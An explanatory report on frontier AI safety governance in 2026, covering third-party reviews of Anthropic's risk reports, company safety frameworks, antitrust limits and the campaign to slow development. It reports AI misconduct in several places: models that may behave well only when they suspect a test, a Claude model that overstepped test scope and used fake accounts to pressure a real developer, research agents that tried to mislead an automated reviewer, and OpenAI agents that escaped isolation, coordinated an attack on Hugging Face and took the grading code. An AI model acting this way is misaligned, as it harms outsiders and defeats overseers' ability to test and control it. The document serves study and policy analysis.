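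### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer that trains a model well still has to show that the training worked. The most ambitious public attempt is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In one section, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company had called this risk "very low" six months earlier.

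The argument rests on Anthropic's claims that its models probably can't do much in secret, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A model might have hidden faults that appear only in certain contexts, but Anthropic expects these to cause little harm. It also claims that its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, that it has considered the right threats, and that nobody has deliberately built misalignment into the models.

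METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

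Limited capability is only a temporary safeguard. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until late 2025. If models become capable of causing a catastrophe, the conclusion that risk is low will have to rest on evidence about alignment, which METR found inadequate.

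Anthropic supports its third claim, that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers two of these strong enough only for "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining the evidence. This is a weakness because the four kinds may not be independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model has a severe hidden fault, and each piece of evidence is four times as likely if the model has no such fault. If the four pieces are independent, the probability of a fault falls to 1 in 257. If a single blind spot could explain all four, they count as one piece and the probability is 1 in 5. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since models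 that behave well whenever they suspect a test could produce both good test results and a good record for earlier models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that several layers of safety techniques help much less if they tend to fail together.

METR's own verdict also calls for some caution. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its argument but did not test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

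METR (2026) reached the same verdict in an earlier review of a different section of Anthropic's previous report, on whether AI could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied on its own tests instead, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A government without its own tests would have had to trust the company's assessment.

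### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic says one limitation of its risk report is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, later reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

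An evaluation is useful only if behaviour in the test predicts behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detected no test in 1,000 trials, testers would expect about 20 incidents. If it detects the test in 960 of them, misbehaviour can occur only in the other 40, and there is a 45% chance that testers see none. They might then approve a model that will misbehave in 2% of cases in real use.

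The 96% figure shows that good results prove less than they seem to. It does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave as it would otherwise. Bad results are still informative, although suspicion can distort them too. Kutasov and colleagues think that some models treat an invented dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and play the villain.

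The institute's earlier test of Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to make evaluations more realistic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), testers switched off the model's cyber safeguards, deliberately gave it internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. This protects outsiders but makes the tests easier to distinguish from ordinary use.

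Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Even a developer and a government laboratory with unusually good access could not settle this, so nobody can say how much safer the newer models are.

Interpretability research could in principle let researchers understand a model's internal calculations well enough to check whether it was behaving well only because it was being tested. Anthropic has one of the leading teams in this field. In the December update, Lindsey wrote that the team was shifting away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into readable text is going better,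 and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

The change of plan seems sensible if powerful models are only a year or two away. It also makes interpretability less likely to give outsiders the proof they lack any time soon. They would need access to a model's internal workings and a tool they could trust, and they now usually have neither.

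### What governments can do

Governments can pay for research that companies neglect. A company that discovers a better way to test for deception bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit, so it has reason to spend too little. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. That is roughly 0.2% of the $10 billion that a single developer would have to spend on AI over three years to be in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. Governments can also provide computing power, since academics can't afford to train large models. California's SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster, but the legislature would have to fund it.

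Government institutes can also do the testing themselves. The British institute and CAISI in the United States have no product to sell, and their staff can work with classified information about weapons or hacking that a company should not see. They give officials their own source of expertise. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) explained what AI agents had been observed doing. The senators were relying for this explanation on the president of METR, a private organisation whose access depends on the companies.

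Giving outside testers access to a model before release can make a practical difference within days. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how outside testers received an OpenAI model on October 26. One early version, supplied with a layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, a safeguard against biological misuse. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on October 30 and received new versions on November 6, including one that refused every request in that test. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were probably never exposed, but the testers had found a weakness in one of the layers.

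These arrangements depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but each could have declined. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's conclusion. Government officials could review such evidence in confidence.

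A law could require companies to give outside researchers access to their models. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this. Signatories must give suitable outside evaluators free access to many of their riskiest models after release, and must not retaliate against them for good-faith testing. None of the three state laws sets a minimum amount of safety research. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A legal quota would be hard to enforce, because a company could relabel ordinary product work as safety research. A duty to give outside researchers access seems more useful, because an inspector can check whether they received it.

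Auditors need methods of measurement as well as access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are discussing outside auditing before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether those tests would reveal the danger. Public money would therefore do the most good if it were spent on developing better measurements. Cotra proposes that companies publish more of their evidence so that outside scientists can argue about it.

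### Whether research can do the job without other measures

Safety techniques can spread quickly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) published a paper and code for a method related to the one in *Teaching Claude Why*, in which a model reads documents about its intended values before the usual alignment training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, studies whether training a model to be helpful in realistic situations makes it behave better elsewhere. Competitors are evidently working on the same problem, though no treaty obliges them to. Few customers want an assistant that might blackmail them, so these companies also have commercial reasons to use what they learn.

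Developers have less commercial incentive to find and fix faults that customers never notice, so a developer in a hurry may skip an expensive check for hidden misalignment. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also remove the model's good behaviour with further training. And alignment research does little about systemic risks such as mass unemployment.

The deeper disagreement is over whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues argue in *The Problem* (2025) that these methods won't. They expect an artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods to pursue the wrong goals and cause human extinction, and they conclude that only an aggressive policy response could prevent it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan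 Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about later ones. One reason for concern is that alignment training relies on supervisors telling good answers from bad, which becomes difficult once a model understands the subject better than they do.

Experiments in 2026 count against the view that alignment training is purely superficial, since training a model on advice about other people's dilemmas changed how it handled its own. But Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent models is still an unsolved problem. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away can reasonably hope that research will catch up. If it is only a few years away, other measures are needed to give researchers more time.

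Safety research can also speed up the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and others developed partly for safety reasons, helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. The overlap between safety and capabilities research may be growing as AI does more of the research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, observes that an AI needs almost the same skills to run alignment experiments as to run experiments that make models more capable. He therefore doesn't consider it a priority to speed up that kind of automation, which companies will pursue anyway. He would rather have AI help with conceptual work, such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it.

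### Letting AI do the safety work

The most hopeful response is that AI can do part of the safety research, so that safety improves as fast as capability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) on ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier studies, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and shared their results. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers used a separate test, unknown to the agents, to check whether improvements were real.

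The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on larger models. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original safety score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a researcher.

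The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The methods may also have weakened instruction following. Scores for it fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the experiment's check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent only repeated an attempt in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans.

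A smaller experiment is closer to the situation that matters, in which an existing model helps to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If the audit measures the right thing, this is strong evidence that AI can take over a good deal of routine alignment work.

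Choosing what to measure is harder to automate. frmsaul (*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, 2026) suggests giving AI the tasks with a clear numerical score, so that people can spend their time deciding which numbers matter. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) tested whether models could help with that kind of judgement. They asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals, let them discuss their disagreements, and kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred. A human researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

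With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported a rerun of the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose points. Even so, the rerun shows no sign that this skill is improving along with models' other skills. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness outside safety research. They compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what scientists went on to publish, and the models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

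*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models and 24 human experts chose experiments to make AI more capable, using open-ended problems typical of frontier AI development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost. These problems have scores that show whether an experiment worked, whereas a hidden alignment fault may have no test. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only in agents that work for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, in which case automation could widen the gap between the two that it was meant to close.

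## Company safety frameworks and joint commitments

If models become dangerous faster than researchers learn to make them safe, developers could hold the models back until safeguards are ready. Most leading companies have promised something like this in their safety frameworks. These promises have changed how companies release some models, but they have become more conditional as models have approached the most serious thresholds.

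### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Anthropic published the first full framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

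Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and xAI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments provide for no inspector and no penalty. Only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025.

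Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Unlike the body that US nuclear operators set up to inspect their plants, the Forum does not inspect its members.

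### From a danger to a safeguard

In a safety framework, a developer names a danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and then sets a threshold for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for such weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

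The company then tests the model. Specialists might question it about the hardest steps, or compare how well novices plan the work with and without its help. If the model crosses the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the company applies the safeguards it named in advance. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold include filters that block dangerous answers, access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights. A company that can't put its safeguards in place is supposed to hold the model back.

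Anthropic followed this procedure in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later. These are good examples of frameworks influencing company conduct, because neither company had proof of danger and both accepted extra cost. They are also fairly easy cases, because the safeguards already existed.

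### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns a less tangible danger. If AI speeds up AI research, every other dangerous capability may arrive sooner, leaving the company less time to prepare.

Under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met in either of two situations. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

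- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

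Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain. To achieve that in one year while computing power only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

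The people doing the research would have to speed up even more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power then takes about 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a multiple of four to nine at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten now, since faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Agreement between a rough model and an informal survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that doubling the rate of progress involves a much larger change inside the company.

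METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, investigating Anthropic's progress. It examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

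Outsiders would have struggled to reach this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump at Mythos. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion is natural if one compares the current pace with the past pace, but less clear if one compares it with what the pace would be now without AI assistance. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress without it would now be about 1.2 times the old pace. The actual pace, at twice the old one, is only about 1.7 times that. This calculation takes a tentative percentage very literally, but it shows how a company could accept METR's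 figures and still deny that it had met its own definition.

### What the public was told in August

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The unredacted version was less definite. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

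METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and objected that the public version understated the acceleration. The public version correctly put the factor at less than two, but "roughly two" would have been much more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

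Anthropic's position then changed within days. On November 2, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment on November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not by what it had observed in existing ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it had written that the model did not meet it, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company decide based on what it expects. This is sensible, since a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research is done. But the forecasts behind the decision are not public, so nobody outside the company can check them.

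Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. American securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in a share registration. These investor protections may therefore have contributed more to this disclosure than anything in the safety policy.

### What meeting the threshold triggered

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search those logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to examine its models' alignment systematically and to become better than the participants in its reward programme at finding ways around its safeguards. It will cover all this in risk reports that at least one outside expert must review. In the November filing, Anthropic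 said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

Anthropic's policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, and its controls on staff should be strong enough to bind the chief executive. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

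A gap in the wording could also let Anthropic argue that the rule requiring full outside review of heavily redacted reports does not apply yet. The rule applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic says the threshold has been met but does not say that any existing model has crossed it. Its broader plan for the threshold still calls for outside review.

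Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far below the relevant threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic gave up this rule nine months before announcing that it had met its most serious threshold, which invites suspicion whatever the company's reasons.

### How the frameworks differ and how they have changed

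The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a similar structure but set different thresholds and differ in what happens when one is reached. The table shows how each framework treats automated research. OpenAI's column shows its framework before the 2026 changes.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most serious threshold** | Double the normal pace of progress, or replacement of all researchers | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or a superhuman AI researcher | Full automation of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost |
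| **Response** | Security projects, monitoring and outside review | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| **If rivals do less** | Promises to delay depend on competitors | May relax its safeguards | May not adopt all its measures |

A developer would reach Anthropic's threshold much earlier than OpenAI's but would have to do less in response. One making progress at twice the normal speed has met Anthropic's threshold but is far from the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's. Comparing only the thresholds, and not what they require, would therefore make Anthropic look stricter than it is.

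Other developers promise less. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 set precise numerical limits, but one of them would allow the company to release a model that lied up to half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

Anthropic's list of past amendments includes some that weakened its commitments and others that strengthened them. In October 2024 the company extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply to that model. In April 2026 it strengthened outside scrutiny by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, demand external reviews and approve the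 reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction in a public risk report, but narrowed its promise of an unredacted copy from all regular staff to at least 200 employees.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework was the largest loosening. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, but its own safeguards are worse than theirs. It makes no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

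This is how a player would behave in the assurance game, in which each side will slow down if the other does. Anthropic can reasonably say that its restraint alone would not make the world safe. But rivals could rely on its earlier, unconditional promise without first proving anything about themselves. The new promise depends on evidence about competitors' safeguards that they mostly do not publish.

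OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its safety rules in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite them after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI described the result in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Models must be reviewed before they move from research to use by staff, and again before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

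Safety cases, which come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, shift the burden of proof to the developer, who has to argue that a model is safe rather than wait for a test to reveal a problem. Google DeepMind already used them for some of its thresholds. In the nuclear industry, a regulator can reject the operator's argument. METR had no such authority over Anthropic's February report. It found the report's evidence on automated research inadequate, though it agreed that the risk was very low. OpenAI's new rules are a clear improvement on testing only before public release, but their value depends on whether somebody with the authority to say no is willing to do so.

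### How far voluntary promises can go

Companies adopted voluntary frameworks quickly. Anthropic had one almost two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and American state legislators later copied much of the approach. Companies can also correct technical mistakes faster than legislators, who might take years to fix an ambiguity in a statute. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified that its research threshold would not be met if AI merely kept progress from slowing down.

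A drawback of company safety frameworks is that the same company writes the rules, decides whether it has met them and can amend them. METR found an example of poor self-assessment in Anthropic's February report, which overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR reported roughly this pattern nine months later.

Commercial pressure makes self-grading harder. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI accelerates its own research. If so, Anthropic has to decide how dangerous this acceleration is while telling investors that its business depends on it. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has probably disclosed more than any competitor, so these problems are unlikely to be smaller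 elsewhere.

Some companies barely take part. xAI published only a draft before the Paris deadline, then missed its own deadline for the final version. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but nobody had the power to penalise it. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on existential safety, meaning their plans for extreme risks from future systems. In the grades reproduced by Grey and Segerie, Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind got a D−, and OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek all failed. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it may grade harshly, but the differences between companies are still informative.

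State laws now make some promises enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under those laws. These frameworks may not include everything a company has promised. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements, including California's, in separate compliance documents, so breaching its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break California's rule.

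### When a failure affects many companies at once

Even a company that follows a good framework has planned mainly for its own models. Suppose attackers found a technique that disabled the safeguards on five companies' models on the same day. Each would have rules for its own model, but none would know whether the others intended to cut off access, warn hospitals and banks, or wait for more evidence.

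*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) finds that the frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and treat each hazard separately. They have no agreed plan, for example, for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, or for a model that copies itself to outside computers but does not improve itself further. Companies lack a common vocabulary for such events, an agreed way to escalate them, and shared knowledge of what each would do.

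Mengesha explains the gap as another collective action problem. Everyone benefits when companies are ready to respond, but the company that keeps staff on standby or promises to withdraw a product bears the cost. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments based on climate change, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold was, even though they understood the stakes. Players contributed less because they expected others to do the same.

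The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them, including what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. For example, a developer might promise to test its own model within 24 hours of learning that a rival's safeguards had failed. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, most of which could stay confidential. A company with a good plan might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act on its plan could forfeit a bond.

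The paper is a conceptual argument, and nobody has tried the registry. Mengesha acknowledges that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, that companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that a full set of filings might create false confidence. A small version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. That seems modest enough to be worth trying. By California's account, OpenAI learned what its agents were doing during the Hugging Face attack only when the victim called. An agreed channel between the two companies might have saved time.

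### What competitors may agree

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A shared method for testing whether models can help make weapons is probably lawful, because it restricts neither prices nor output. An agreement to delay the next generation of models by six months looks much more like a limit on output.

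Concern for safety is a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Agreements about technology can also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing, with Daimler, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might be more lenient with AI developers that agreed to protect the public better, but few corporate lawyers would want their client to be the test case.

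In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and early in 2026 they asked for comments on possible replacements. Congress has not passed an antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements.

Companies can reduce the antitrust risk in some ways. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, although a favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. Companies that notify the government of a joint research project face lower damages if they lose a case over it. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mengesha's registry would carry less risk than a pact, because each company would file its own plan with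 a public authority instead of negotiating with its rivals.

The law therefore gives developers considerable room to share test methods and warnings, but very little to agree among themselves to slow down. They may still lobby together for a government to impose a limit, and in 2026 several of their chief executives backed a call for a slowdown.

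## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier development

The idea of slowing AI down came from outside the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but none did. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that prominent researchers such as Bengio supported the letter, but that Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so safety researchers would have had little to study.

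In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed on a safe way to build it and the public strongly supported doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, but no leader of an AI company was among the early signatories. Less than a year later, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slowdown.

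### The break-in at Hugging Face

A test that went wrong did much to change their position. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could break into computers. It had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to write to a shared message board. They used it to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of messages at more than 70,000. The agents seem to have been trying mainly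 to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

That resembles reward hacking, except that hundreds of agents cooperated and the victim was a real company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI also disclosed that on July 19 five agents had run commands on its own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

Six days is a short time to reconstruct the behaviour of 1,200 agents, and the motive is inferred from what they did and wrote. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions.

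### From a staff letter to Amodei's call

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including chief executives and chief scientists. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200.

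The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time" (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

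Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that recent government restrictions might explain it. Officials had suspended Anthropic's models in June, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. The vagueness made the letter easy to sign, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

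OpenAI was the first to slow down, announcing on August 18 that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face attack. It released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

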